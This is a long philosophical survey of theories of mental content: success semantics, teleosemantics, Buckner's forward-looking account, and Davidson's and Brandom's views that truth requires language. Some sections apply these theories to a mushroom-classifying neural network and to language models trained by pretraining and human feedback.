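An action usually depends on several beliefs. The cook may be right about the water but wrongly think pasta takes an hour to cook, and then her dinner will be a failure. Simon Blackburn complains that there may always be "an indefinite amount of rubbish" in someone's head that will make an action fail.

In *Success semantics*, a sequel to Whyte's paper, Nanay (2012) says the usual reply works like solving simultaneous equations. Suppose beliefs 1, 2 and 3 together cause one action, beliefs 1, 4 and 5 cause another, and beliefs 1, 6 and 7 cause a third. Each action's success conditions give the combined truth conditions of the beliefs that caused it, and the part common to all three is the truth condition of belief 1. This reply works as long as every failure comes from a false belief.

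Robert Brandom pointed out in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that ignorance can make an action fail as easily as error can. Someone reaches for a glass of water without knowing that it is glued to the table. She fails to get a drink, but she had no false belief about the glue, because she had never thought about it. So even if all her beliefs were true, that did not guarantee success.

Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay replies that people can be motivated to act without believing this, as long as they don't believe there is an obstacle. People often try things they think might not work. Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whichever one would guarantee success if it were true. But then it is true by definition that the beliefs together guarantee success, and Nanay thinks this makes the theory empty. González de Prado Salas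 thinks Nanay dismisses the theory too quickly, because we could still learn something about a belief by comparing the different actions it leads to.

Dokic and Engel try to show that the missing beliefs are implicit. Someone who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working, even if the thought never occurs to her. Similarly, someone who lifts a glass is in a position to know that it was not glued down. They call this implicit knowledge and think it answers the objection that the theory requires agents to have endless beliefs about glue, gravity and so on. But as González de Prado Salas points out, this knowledge comes from succeeding. Someone whose glass is stuck does not have it, and her failure gives her no grounds for thinking that the glass is loose. To explain her failure, the theory needs an implicit *false* belief, which Dokic and Engel have not supplied.

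D. H. Mellor's version relies on circumstances instead of extra beliefs. In his main example, he wants a cider, believes that a certain pub is open and walks there. Mellor says that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for getting the cider "in its circumstances", meaning given everything else that success depends on. Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, asks which circumstances these are. If they are just the ones in which Mellor gets a cider if and only if the pub is open, the theory is trivial. Mellor's text suggests that they are instead the circumstances in which his belief and his desire are each necessary, and jointly sufficient, for the walk. Rumfitt shows that the theory is then false. The pub's being open is not sufficient, because Mellor might want a cider enough to walk there, believing that he has money, and find that he has none. It is not necessary either,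 because the pub might be closed and a friend might hand him a bottle of cider in the car park.

González de Prado Salas argues that the theory would still face a problem even if agents had beliefs that ruled out every obstacle. To find the content of the cook's belief about the water, we would have to separate it from all the conditions about obstacles, and some obstacles affect many actions at once. For example, someone might knock over the pot just after the pasta or the thermometer goes in. Even if we find another action that this would not spoil, there may always be a further obstacle that threatens everything the cook is disposed to do with her belief. The problem is worst for young children and animals, who may use a given state for only a few actions. Many of these obstacles are far-fetched, but they still matter because Whyte requires a guarantee of success.

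Blackburn doesn't require a correct representation to guarantee that actions based on it succeed. He starts from the parts of a representation, and holds that a part refers to a thing if, when actions based on representations containing that part succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. An action can then fail through bad luck without affecting what the representation is about. González de Prado Salas responds with the example of a bird catching an insect. The bird succeeds partly because of where the insect is and partly because of the state of the air. Someone studying flight would mention the air when explaining the catch, but someone studying diet would not. If explanations vary with people's interests in this way, Blackburn needs some other reason for saying that the bird represents the insect rather than the air.

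### Half-beliefs and desires

People hold many beliefs with less than full confidence. Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, imagines that Ida believes something with a strength of 0.5 and is offered a bet that pays $500 if the belief is false and costs her nothing if it is true. She wants money, so she may well accept, and her action succeeds only if the belief is false. Success semantics therefore seems to give her belief the opposite of its real content.

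The standard reply, which Dokic and Engel repeat, is that the content of a partial belief is whatever condition would guarantee the success of the actions the belief would cause if it were a full belief. If Ida were certain, the bet would offer her nothing. Dokic and Engel add that we cannot say how strongly someone believes something until we know what they believe. Tang rejects the reply. One difficulty is that a stronger version of Ida's state would be a different state with different effects, and we would need a way to tell that its content was the same.

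The theory also takes the contents of desires for granted. When the rat presses the lever, it might want food and believe that the lever delivers food, or it might want exercise and believe that the lever provides exercise. Either combination would lead it to press. We can't assume that the rat wanted whatever made it stop pressing, because an injection that killed its appetite would also make it stop, even though it did not want an injection.

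Mellor accepts that beliefs, desires and actions can only be defined together, and compares them to force and mass in Newton's physics. Other philosophers use evolutionary history to define the contents of desires, and use success semantics only for beliefs. Dokic and Engel reject this approach because they think that what satisfies a desire cannot be explained independently. If they are right, success semantics describes how the contents of mental states depend on one another, but not how any of them could arise from something without content.

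### States that guide the hand

Nanay concludes that the theory fails for beliefs and returns to something closer to Ramsey's original suggestion. He applies this version only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede an action and guide it. To pick up an apple, for example, you have to represent its position to know where to reach, its size to know how wide to open your hand, and its weight to know how hard to lift.

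Nanay argues that pragmatic representations are not beliefs. He describes a museum exhibit in which visitors throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then learn to compensate. When they take off the goggles, they miss again until they readjust. While they readjust, they see the basket in the same place and their beliefs about it stay the same, so Nanay concludes that the pragmatic representation must be what changes. Animals that chase prey or run from predators must also have pragmatic representations, whether or not they have beliefs.

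A correct pragmatic representation does not guarantee success, since the apple might explode when you touch it. Nanay requires only that its correctness condition, C, make success more likely:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

The left side is the probability of success if C holds, and the right side is the probability if it does not. The inequality must hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, which deals with the rubbish that worried Blackburn. Nanay also requires that the action not be merely part of a larger action that C makes more likely to succeed. This prevents a state that guides a whole grasp from being only about the reach that begins it.

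González de Prado Salas objects that far too many conditions pass this test. He imagines a frog that represents a fly as being in a certain position and shoots its tongue there. Suppose (with invented figures) that the fly is equally likely to be in any of 100 positions, and that the frog catches it 90 per cent of the time if it is where the frog aims, 20 per cent of the time if it is just to the right, and never otherwise. The frog's average chance of success over the 99 positions other than the one just to the right is about 0.9 per cent. The condition that the fly is just to the right therefore passes, because it makes success about 22 times as likely, even though the frog represents the fly as being somewhere else. The much vaguer condition that the fly is in the same hemisphere as the frog also passes.

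The obvious repair, choosing the condition that raises the probability most, favours the position the frog aimed at over its neighbour. But it also puts the obstacles back in the content, because the probability is higher still if the fly is in that position *and* no falling leaf is in the way. Nanay could exclude them by considering only normal circumstances, but he would have to say what is normal without relying on the content he wants to explain.

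### Rumfitt's alternative

Rumfitt thinks these theories overlook where beliefs come from. Someone pretending that it is raining may put up an umbrella and behave in every way as if it were. But if he can plainly see that it isn't, he does not believe that it is raining, because beliefs have to respond to evidence. A theory of content should therefore consider the grounds for a belief as well as the actions it leads to.

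Rumfitt also doubts that any such theory can do without truth. A ground for a belief is a reason to think it true, and what follows from a set of beliefs is what must be true if they all are. He therefore proposes a "tempered pragmatism", in which truth and content help to explain each other and neither is defined in terms of success. On his account, the content of a statement is the conditions in which it would be true and those in which it would be false. It has this content because these conditions best fit how competent speakers use the statement, including what they take it to commit them to.

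Success is then part of the evidence for a truth condition and no longer defines it. This avoids the problem of obstacles, because a theorist looking for the best fit can ignore the pot that someone might knock over. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to the rat, because Rumfitt explains fit through the practice of competent speakers. An animal's truth conditions would have to fit something else.

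### A network without desires

A network that only labels photographs, such as the mushroom network, has no desires. Its hidden states never combine with different goals to produce different actions. On Whyte's principle, these states therefore have no truth conditions.

The training signal is the nearest thing a neural network has to a desire. If we count an output as successful when it matches the label, and say that a hidden state's truth condition is whatever guarantees the match, then the state is about labels. So if the people who labelled the photographs had consistently mistaken one species for another, a state that reproduced their mistake would be true. The training signal also differs from a desire because it changes the weights during training and plays no part once the network is in use.

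The people who use the network do have desires. Someone who wants a safe supper throws away the mushrooms the program labels poisonous, and a toxicologist collecting samples keeps them. Both succeed only if the mushrooms are poisonous. Varying the users' desires narrows down the meaning of the printed word, just as varying the cook's desires narrowed down the content of her belief. But when the users decide what to do, they combine their desires with the printed word, not with the network's hidden state.

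Success semantics would apply more naturally to a system that could pursue different goals. A robot might, for example, receive its current goal as part of its input. One of its internal states makes it head for a doorway when the goal is to leave the room, and block the same doorway when the goal is to keep a dog in. We could hold that state fixed, vary the goal and look for the condition that every success requires, without first deciding whether the goal was a genuine desire. But with only these two goals, the state could mean either that there is a doorway ahead or that there is a gap wide enough for both a robot and a dog.

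## Content fixed by what selection and learning rewarded

Success semantics is of little use for a frog that snaps at flies, because frogs may have no desires. Teleosemanticists instead ask which past successes explain why a creature has an internal state, or why the state has its effects, and they take the state's correctness condition from the answer. The state is wrong if it occurs when that condition does not hold.

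This approach needs a notion of function that allows for failure. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains that on the usual account, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait exists today because selection favoured earlier versions of it for producing that effect. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer perform it. Most instances of a trait can even fail to perform their function. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is their function.

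### An indicator that learning puts to work

Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning. Buckner (2022) describes and criticises his account in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. On this account, a young bird learning to catch insects has a neural state that becomes active when an insect flies past, so the state indicates insects in the way that smoke indicates fire. At first the state has no particular effect on the bird's behaviour. But when the bird happens to peck while the state is active, it often gets food, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and the pecking. Eventually the state triggers pecking by itself.

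Dretske distinguishes two causes of the bird's next peck. The triggering cause is the activity of the neural state. The structuring cause is what explains why this state came to control pecking, here the fact that it indicated insects. Because learning recruited the state for this reason, Dretske holds that it now has the function of indicating insects and misrepresents if a drifting seed sets it off. Its content also helps explain the bird's behaviour, since the state would not control pecking if it had not indicated insects.

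The difficulty is that the state indicated several things at once while the bird was learning. These invented figures show how often each was present when the state was active.

| What was present | Share of the state's occurrences during learning |
|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving speck | 100% |
| Prey | 90% |
| A fly | 80% |
| A housefly | 60% |

Dretske at first required perfect correlation. On this definition, a state N indicates a property F only if the probability of F given N is 1:

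P(F | N) = 1

Only the speck meets this requirement, so the state has a single content. But the bird then makes no mistake when it pecks at a drifting seed, because the seed is also a small, dark, moving speck. The state could mean *prey* only if nothing but prey had triggered it during learning, and errors could begin only afterwards, in a different environment. Buckner thinks this is unrealistic. Animals make mistakes while they learn, and the signals available to them are noisy and sometimes deceptive. People also keep improving their skills for decades, so there may be no point at which learning ends and errors become possible.

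Dretske later allowed weaker correlations. The state can then mean *prey* even if something else triggered it a tenth of the time during learning, and those occurrences count as errors. But it could equally mean *fly* or *housefly*, with more errors, or *speck*, with none. Reinforcement does not determine which of these the state means, because reinforcement depends only on how well a stimulus predicts reward, and all four properties predict it to some degree. Dretske saw that without a definite function, we can always excuse a state's errors by changing our minds about what it was supposed to indicate. Buckner sees this as a dilemma, because the strict definition leaves too little room for error and the weaker one leaves the content undetermined.

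### What the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan's theory starts with the mechanisms that respond to a signal, which she calls its consumers, rather than those that produce it. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which helps them only if an eagle is near. The call therefore means that there is an eagle, even if monkeys often make it when they see an aeroplane or a fast-moving cloud. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

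Honeybees provide Millikan with another example. A bee that has found nectar dances for other bees, and the direction and duration of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. The bees that watch it fly off accordingly, and their flight achieves its purpose only if there is nectar at that place. A dance that sends them to an empty field is therefore false. (The dance may also be an instruction to go there, and the philosopher Daniel Hutto accepts much of what Millikan says about functions but denies that they make such signals true or false.)

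A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. Selection cannot have favoured that particular dance, but it did favour the general system that matches dances to places, and the new dance gets its function from that system. Likewise, a chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown it has never been before, and the shade still has the function of matching the branch. Papineau explains new thoughts in the same way. He doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, but the thought gets its truth condition from the general system by which people build thoughts out of concepts. The concepts may get their functions from learning, which keeps some mental responses and discards others, much as natural selection does with organisms.

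Papineau states the theory for any consumer that responds to a state R with behaviour B and whose function is to bring about an end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E, and is true if C holds and false otherwise. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival and C is the presence of an eagle.

Papineau means "true" literally. He holds that even a picture or a perception has a truth condition, though one that is hard to put into words, because every representation divides the ways the world might be into those that fit it and those that do not. Crane could agree that a perception fits some situations and not others, and still deny that its content is a proposition. Papineau's theory explains how a brain state can have something to match, but it includes no separate argument for calling the match truth rather than accuracy.

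Papineau rejects the common objection that evolution favours useful states whether or not they are true. Nesse's false alarms seem to support the objection, since a monkey may do best if most of its eagle calls are false. Papineau replies that the false alarms bring no benefit. A monkey that looks up at a cloud wastes its effort, and the tendency to call survives because of the rare occasions when there is an eagle. He treats lucky successes similarly. A thirsty monkey that wrongly believes there is water in a stream may find a pool on the way. It gets a drink, but the belief has not performed its own function of matching the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

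Some beliefs might be useful precisely because they are false. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and this makes them more enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool. It boosts people's confidence, and it guides them towards whatever they want. A false belief can still boost confidence, but it will misguide someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100. Papineau holds that only the guiding function fixes content. A critic could object that he chooses this function because it gives the right answer, but he can reply that it is the one all beliefs share.

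### Is the frog's state about flies?

Jerry Fodor challenged teleosemanticists to say what a frog's brain state represents when it makes the frog shoot out its tongue at a passing insect. A healthy frog snaps at any small, black, moving thing, and Fodor argued that evolution could just as well have designed its visual system to respond to such things as to insects. Papineau's first reply is that frogs gain nothing from catching specks of dirt. But a frog also gains nothing from an insect it fails to swallow or digest. By the same reasoning, the state might mean that there is something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients, or even an aid to reproduction.

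Papineau stops this series with the notion of a specific function, which he takes from Karen Neander. The heart and the lungs both help to circulate oxygen, but pumping is specific to the heart. If the blood carries no oxygen, the heart may be doing its job while the lungs fail to do theirs. Desires can have specific functions too. A desire for water has performed its function once the person drinks, whatever then happens in her stomach. Frogs do not seem to have desires of this kind, because separate streams of information guide their prey-catching, obstacle avoidance and escape from threats, and brain damage can affect one of these abilities without the others. But the prey-catching system still has the specific function of catching insects, which other systems then swallow and digest. The state that guides the tongue is part of this system, so Papineau concludes that it means there is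 a flying insect in a certain direction.

The notion of a specific function deals with the chain of effects from catching to digesting, but not with what Artiga calls the vertical problem. The thing on the frog's tongue is a flying insect, a piece of food and a small, dark, edible object. Catching it is a single event under all three descriptions, so the notion does not settle which one the frog's state represents. Neander argued that the state means *small black thing*. Papineau thinks she went wrong by assuming that a speck of mud flying past cannot by itself make a healthy frog misrepresent.

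Papineau's theory has a stranger consequence in a case that Paul Pietroski invented. Creatures called kimu have only one enemy, the snorf, which hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing hills. A mutation enables one kimu to detect red things and inclines it to approach them. It climbs a hill each morning to see the sunrise, so it escapes the snorf and passes on the mutation. Approaching red things helped kimu only when it took them away from snorf, so on Papineau's theory the new state means something like *no snorf here*, even though it seems natural to say that it means *red*. Papineau accepts this, but adds that if kimu also used the state to find apples or avoid blood, the condition common to all these uses might well be redness.

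### Relations that explain success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) develops a theory of representations that are simpler than beliefs, desires and conscious states, and that guide behaviour without them. As the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Shea counts a behaviour as successful if its outcome is of a kind that helped to create or maintain the disposition to behave in that way. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the individual's own survival, since an animal that finds food stays alive to look for food again.

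Shea then looks for a relation between internal states and the world that explains how the system achieved these outcomes. It may be a correlation, as in Dretske's account, or a structural correspondence, as in Churchland's maps, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Structural correspondences are too common to give states content by themselves. The distances in a frog's activation space might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. The colours of a person's neurons might also correspond to something around her, but they would represent nothing, because no process in her brain responds to them.

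Place cells in a rat's brain are a more promising case. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. The rat's success then depends on how well the pattern matches the layout of its surroundings.

Shea's theory supplies a rule that Churchland's account lacked for determining which domain a learned space maps. The space maps whatever domain it has to match to produce the success that kept the behaviour going. This rule uses behavioural success, which Churchland had excluded from his definition of accuracy, but only to determine which domain the space maps. How well the space maps that domain is a separate question, so accuracy can still explain why one rat finds its way better than another.

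On Shea's account, frogs kept snapping at small black things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. The things' size and color do not explain why the habit lasted, so the frog is wrong when it catches a pellet. As Williams reports it, however, this explanation does not settle whether the frog's internal state represents *fly* or *nutritious object*.

### Content as what learning would correct

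Buckner defines a state's content by how the learner would respond to its own mistakes in the future, rather than by the past. Suppose a state N currently responds to a cluster of features F in an environment E. Its content is the property F+ that N would very probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed N at all, provided that this learning works properly and the learner stays in E.

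When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so it is hard to find anything in her past that made her internal state mean *cat* rather than *cat or tiger*. But because children who make this mistake reliably learn to correct it, Buckner concludes that her state already meant *cat* and was wrong about the tiger.

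The correction must not depend on somebody who already knows what the state means, so Buckner relies on prediction error. His main example is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. Like the mushroom network, the model has a hidden layer, but nobody labels its inputs. It receives a stream of information that originates in the senses, predicts each input from the one before, and compares the prediction with what arrives. Backpropagation then changes the weights to reduce the difference.

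Suppose that a plastic decoy sets off an animal's duck state. Because of earlier learning, the state predicts quacking with a strength of 0.8, feathers with 0.9 and floating with 1 (again, invented figures). The decoy floats but has no feathers and never quacks. If we measure error by adding up the squared differences, the result is:

(0.8 − 0)² + (0.9 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 1.45

This number indicates only that something went wrong, not whether the object was a duck or how the state should change. Learning might then make the state depend more on quacking and less on shape. That change will tend to last if it reduces errors; otherwise, further errors will cause further changes.

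The hidden layer has fewer units than the input, so it cannot store every pattern separately. It has to merge patterns that predict the same things and keep the rest separate. Over time, its states settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals usually correspond to natural kinds such as ducks. Once a state is close enough to one of these clusters, further learning will very probably bring it closer, which is why Buckner can assign the state a content before learning has finished.

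This is also why Buckner excludes networks that learn from labels. Whoever supplies the labels already knows what the network's states should respond to, so the meaning to be explained comes from the teacher. If an outside authority told the animal after each attempt whether a duck was present, explaining the meaning of its duck state by these corrections would be circular. Prediction errors avoid this circularity because the learner compares its predictions only with simpler sensory states. Buckner assumes that those states already have a more basic kind of content, which comes from evolution or simple conditioning.

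Fodor remarked that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever, whereas a person who swats at something that merely looks like a fly can discover the mistake. Buckner holds that if a frog cannot revise its state, the state has no forward-looking content, though it may have content of the more basic kind. The bird may be able to revise its state. If experience would teach it to ignore seeds but not beetles, the state means *prey* rather than *speck* or *fly*. Buckner's solution to Dretske's dilemma therefore works only for creatures that can learn from their errors.

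The theory has the advantage of suggesting experiments. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner studied ravens, which guard the food they hide when another raven can see them. Sceptics suspect that animals in such studies, including the chimpanzees in the food-competition tests, respond only to the direction of a competitor's gaze. The ravens first learned to steal food by watching through a peephole while an experimenter hid it. Later they hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching, although there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner concludes that the ravens' internal state had meant *seeing* all along. The experiment is good evidence that ravens can extend the state to a new cue. But it shows what the state meant beforehand only if we already accept that later learning determines earlier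 content.

The definition also makes content depend on the learner's environment and on which revisions are likely there. It seems to follow that the same state could mean different things in two children with identical brains if one will grow up among cats and the other among tigers. Buckner allows that a child's state might lie midway between *cat* and *tiger* and later split in two, and that a series of unlikely experiences could change its content. He treats these possibilities as topics for research, not as problems for his view.

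### What training rewards

Training may not give a network the kind of history these theories require. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary credit-scoring network that learns from millions of past cases, with human assessors' scores as its labels. Trained on different data, the same network might have learned to judge political affiliation. Its weights have their current values because those values brought its outputs closer to the assessors' scores. This resembles selection, although no population of rival networks competes to reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find it unclear whether training is the relevant kind of selection, but note that learning is enough for some theories, including Shea's.

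Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with language models. A model that learns only from text turns words into vectors and vectors into more words, so it is hard to see how its states could be about anything outside language. They call this the vector grounding problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier illustrated the difficulty by imagining a super-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. The octopus sends sensible messages about coconuts, but it has never come across one and seems to have no way of connecting the word with the thing.

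Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world. It must carry information about the thing, and its history must give it a function that involves the thing. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. A model's states can carry information about coconuts, for example, because people who know about coconuts wrote the texts it was trained on. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium likewise depend on what others have told them. Whether models meet the second condition depends on what their training rewards.

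In pretraining, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to what comes next. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a second network learns to imitate the rankings, and its scores become the reward. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital. Williams argues that pretraining gives a model the first task, because it rewards probable words whether or not they make a true sentence. Human feedback can give it the second task. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, and suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt, or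 training on records of a game's moves, can also give a model functions beyond predicting words.

One objection to the claim about human feedback is that raters reward what they believe. Raters who had not heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", and the second network would learn to do the same. A teleosemanticist can reply, as Papineau does about false alarms, that a function need not be fulfilled every time. Raters' approval may have shaped the model in useful ways because it usually went to true answers. But Papineau also identifies a component's specific function with its most immediate effect. The most immediate effect of the model's answers was to win approval, so its function might be only to give answers that raters like.

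Williams adds that a model's overall task does not settle what its internal states represent. A model that only predicts text might work out a country's real capital as an intermediate step, or it might rely entirely on which words occur together. He proposes altering the activity in one layer so that it corresponds more closely either to the real relations between countries and capitals or to the patterns in the text. These sometimes differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The change that improved the model's performance more would suggest which correspondence the model uses. Researchers would have to judge a model that has only been pretrained by whether it produces probable words, and one that has also had human feedback by whether it gives true answers.

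### A duplicate without a history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. On Papineau's theory, the brain states of this "swampman" represent nothing, because neither selection nor learning shaped it. Yet it would react to its surroundings just as a person does, and it seems natural to say that it sees a tree or wants a drink.

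Many teleosemanticists accept this result as a drawback of a good theory. Papineau instead says that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water is, and that an imaginary creature is no more relevant to it than an imaginary kind of water is to chemistry. He concedes that the theory would be false if a swampman really existed. He answers the objection that only a system's present workings matter with a comparison to watches. We could define a watch as anything portable that shows the right time, designed or not, but we would gain nothing, since all real watches have designers and we understand their parts by asking what they are for.

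The neural-network equivalent of swampman is a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. An ordinary copy of a trained network doesn't count, because its weights come from the original's training. The randomly matched network would give the same answer as the trained one for every photograph, but only the trained network's states would have content. Such a match is very unlikely for the mushroom network, which has more than 200,000 weights. We might want a theory of content to help us predict a network's answers or to explain why its states suit their task, and only the explanation requires the network's history.

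The other theories make it easier for the swampman to have contents. On Shea's account, it could acquire functions by staying alive and learning from feedback. Buckner's definition refers to how a state would change in future, which suggests that a swampman able to learn has contents from the start. However, the definition also requires the learning mechanism to function properly. If "properly" means "as selection designed it to", whether the swampman has contents still depends on its past.

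### Do these theories start too late?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system without representations first came to have any. Teleosemanticists count a state that selection favoured as a representation only if other parts of the system use it in the right way, and Wu argues that a system that does this is already organised as a user of content. Dretske's account faces a similar difficulty, since learning can give an indicator its function only in a system that already has a suitable structure. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no representations, and does not deny that teleosemantics may explain why an existing representation has one content rather than another.

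The force of the objection depends on whether we can describe the right kind of use without mentioning content. We seem able to do this for the frog. Activity in certain cells makes the tongue shoot out, which fed the frog's ancestors. Papineau says that to interpret a signal, in the sense his theory needs, is to act on it, not to have a further thought about it. But Wu asks about a more demanding kind of representation, whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer. The frog's state may not be one of these. The objection is therefore more serious for a teleosemantic theory of belief than for one about frogs. Buckner builds on states that already have simpler contents, so he needs another theory to explain where those contents came from.

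### Verdicts on the mushroom network

The theories disagree about whether state R was wrong when it occurred for the 300 edible mushrooms on wet ground in the second forest. The table assumes that the training photographs had the same proportions as the first forest, where 95 per cent of the mushrooms on wet ground were poisonous.

| Theory | What R means | R's response to the 300 mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
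| Dretske, perfect correlation | Wet ground | Right |
| Dretske, weaker correlation | Wet ground or poisonous | Undetermined |
| Millikan and Papineau | Poisonous, or labelled poisonous | Wrong |
| Shea | Poisonous, or labelled poisonous | Wrong |
| Buckner | No forward-looking content | Neither |

For Millikan and Papineau, the consumer of R is the output unit. During training, its response to R succeeded when the photograph was labelled "poisonous", so R's most immediate content is that the mushroom has that label. If we also take into account why people trained the network, R means that the mushroom is poisonous. Wet ground plays the same role here as the red sunrise does for the kimu. Shea's theory gives R the same content, because R's correlation with wet ground produced correct answers only through the connection between wet ground and poison. If people later used R for other purposes,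 such as finding damp places to plant ferns, R might come to mean *wet ground*.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of CLIP makes their verdict on the mushroom network harder to predict. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and they conclude that nothing in this training gives it a function that involves the world, so its states are not grounded. The mushroom network also learned to match photographs with words that people had already attached to them. But a person who checks a mushroom's species before labelling it is judging the world, as is a rater who checks whether a model's answer is true. It is not clear why such a judgement should give a network a function that involves the world only when it follows the network's output.

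Buckner's verdict follows because the network learned from a teacher's labels and cannot detect its own mistakes. The verdict would be different for a network that predicted its own future inputs, including whether the person who ate each mushroom fell ill. In the second forest, such a network would often wrongly predict illness from edible mushrooms on wet ground. If the mushrooms' caps were a better guide, learning would gradually make R respond to the caps instead of the ground. In that case, R would have meant *poisonous* even while it still responded only to the ground.

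## The view that truth enters only with language

Papineau counts a monkey's alarm call for eagles as true or false in the same sense as a sentence. Other philosophers think this stretches the word "true" too far. They hold that only creatures with a language or shared norms have anything that is true or false. They disagree about why, and about whether other creatures have a simpler kind of content or none at all.

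### Davidson on making a mistake

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines designing a robot to survive in hostile country. It has sensors and defences, collects its own energy and learns to tell many things apart. The robot could make mistakes only from the point of view of its designers, who built it for a purpose. Nothing in the design gives it the idea that something might not be as it seems. Davidson takes a similar view of an earthworm that eats poison. The poison was a stimulus that caused the worm to eat, and the worm did not mistake it for food.

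He argues that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. He therefore attributes concepts only to creatures that can be mistaken from their own point of view. Applying a concept in this sense means judging that something is so, which requires understanding that the judgement may be false. A creature therefore cannot have concepts, entertain propositions, make judgements or grasp the idea of truth without doing all four. Even a creature with an inner map of its surroundings would do none of these if it did not understand that the map was a map. A learned space of the kind Churchland describes would not amount to thought, however well its distances matched the world.

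*Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) takes the three premises of the argument that thought also requires language from Davidson's essay *Rational Animals* (1982). The first is that every propositional attitude depends on a background of beliefs. Someone who wonders whether she is looking at a black snake must already believe that snakes are animals, that they have no feet and that they are smaller than mountains. The second is that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Someone who thinks there is a dragon in the closet is surprised when she opens the door and finds none, and Davidson holds that being surprised involves recognising a difference between what one thought and how things are. The third is that only a creature with language can have the concept of belief.

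Davidson supports the claim about language with an idea he calls triangulation. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (Hutto 1998) explains it using a child learning the word "table". The child and the teacher each find tables alike, and the teacher also finds the child's responses to tables alike. Without the teacher, we could say equally well that the child was responding to the table or to the activity of its own nerves. The table is the cause that child and teacher share, so the child's word is about the table. This would solve what Artiga calls the horizontal problem. Once the child also notices how the teacher responds, it can find that they disagree about the same thing, which gives it a use for the idea of being wrong.

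The philosopher William Child objects that a solitary creature might manage this by comparing its present responses with its past ones. Hutto replies that the creature would first have to recognise an object as the same one it met before, which already requires the idea of an object that exists independently of the creature. This reply depends heavily on what "recognise" means, since a bird that flies back to its own nest seems to recognise it in some sense. In a passage that Couto (2022) quotes, Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that communication was the only source of the idea of objective truth.

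### Did Davidson deny that animals think?

Couto thinks Davidson never meant to deny this, and claimed only that we could not confirm that animals think. Suppose a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner, the president of the United States, gets home. A belief that his owner is home would explain the wagging, but a belief that the president is home would explain it equally well. Fido cannot tell us which description he accepts, as a person could. Attributing a belief to him may help us predict what he does, as it may with a heat-seeking missile, but that is not evidence that he literally has the belief.

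Several of Davidson's remarks support this reading. For example, he explains a monkey's warning cry without mentioning beliefs, and adds in brackets that he is not arguing that monkeys have none. But the reading fits his later essays badly. In a 2001 essay, he writes that dumb beasts see and hear all sorts of things, but "do not perceive that anything is the case". His claim about the earthworm also counts against the reading, because it concerns what a mistake is rather than what we can find out.

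Couto herself raises another difficulty. Davidson thought that several interpretations always fit a speaker's words too, so if indeterminacy is a reason to doubt that animals think, it also seems to be a reason to doubt that people do. She replies that language brings in norms of reasoning, which let us judge whether a creature is rational, but she accepts that this may not fully answer the objection.

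If Davidson denied that animals think, then on his view nothing in Fido is true or false. If he denied only that we could confirm that they do, Fido may have a true belief about who has come home, although nobody could establish exactly what Fido believes.

### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which he takes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation to the Arguments*, Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a person who makes the same noise on exactly the same occasions. Both reliably respond one way to red things and another way to other things. But a lump of iron also sorts its surroundings into two kinds, in the sense that it rusts in some and not in others. The person, unlike the parrot or the iron, is also making a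 claim.

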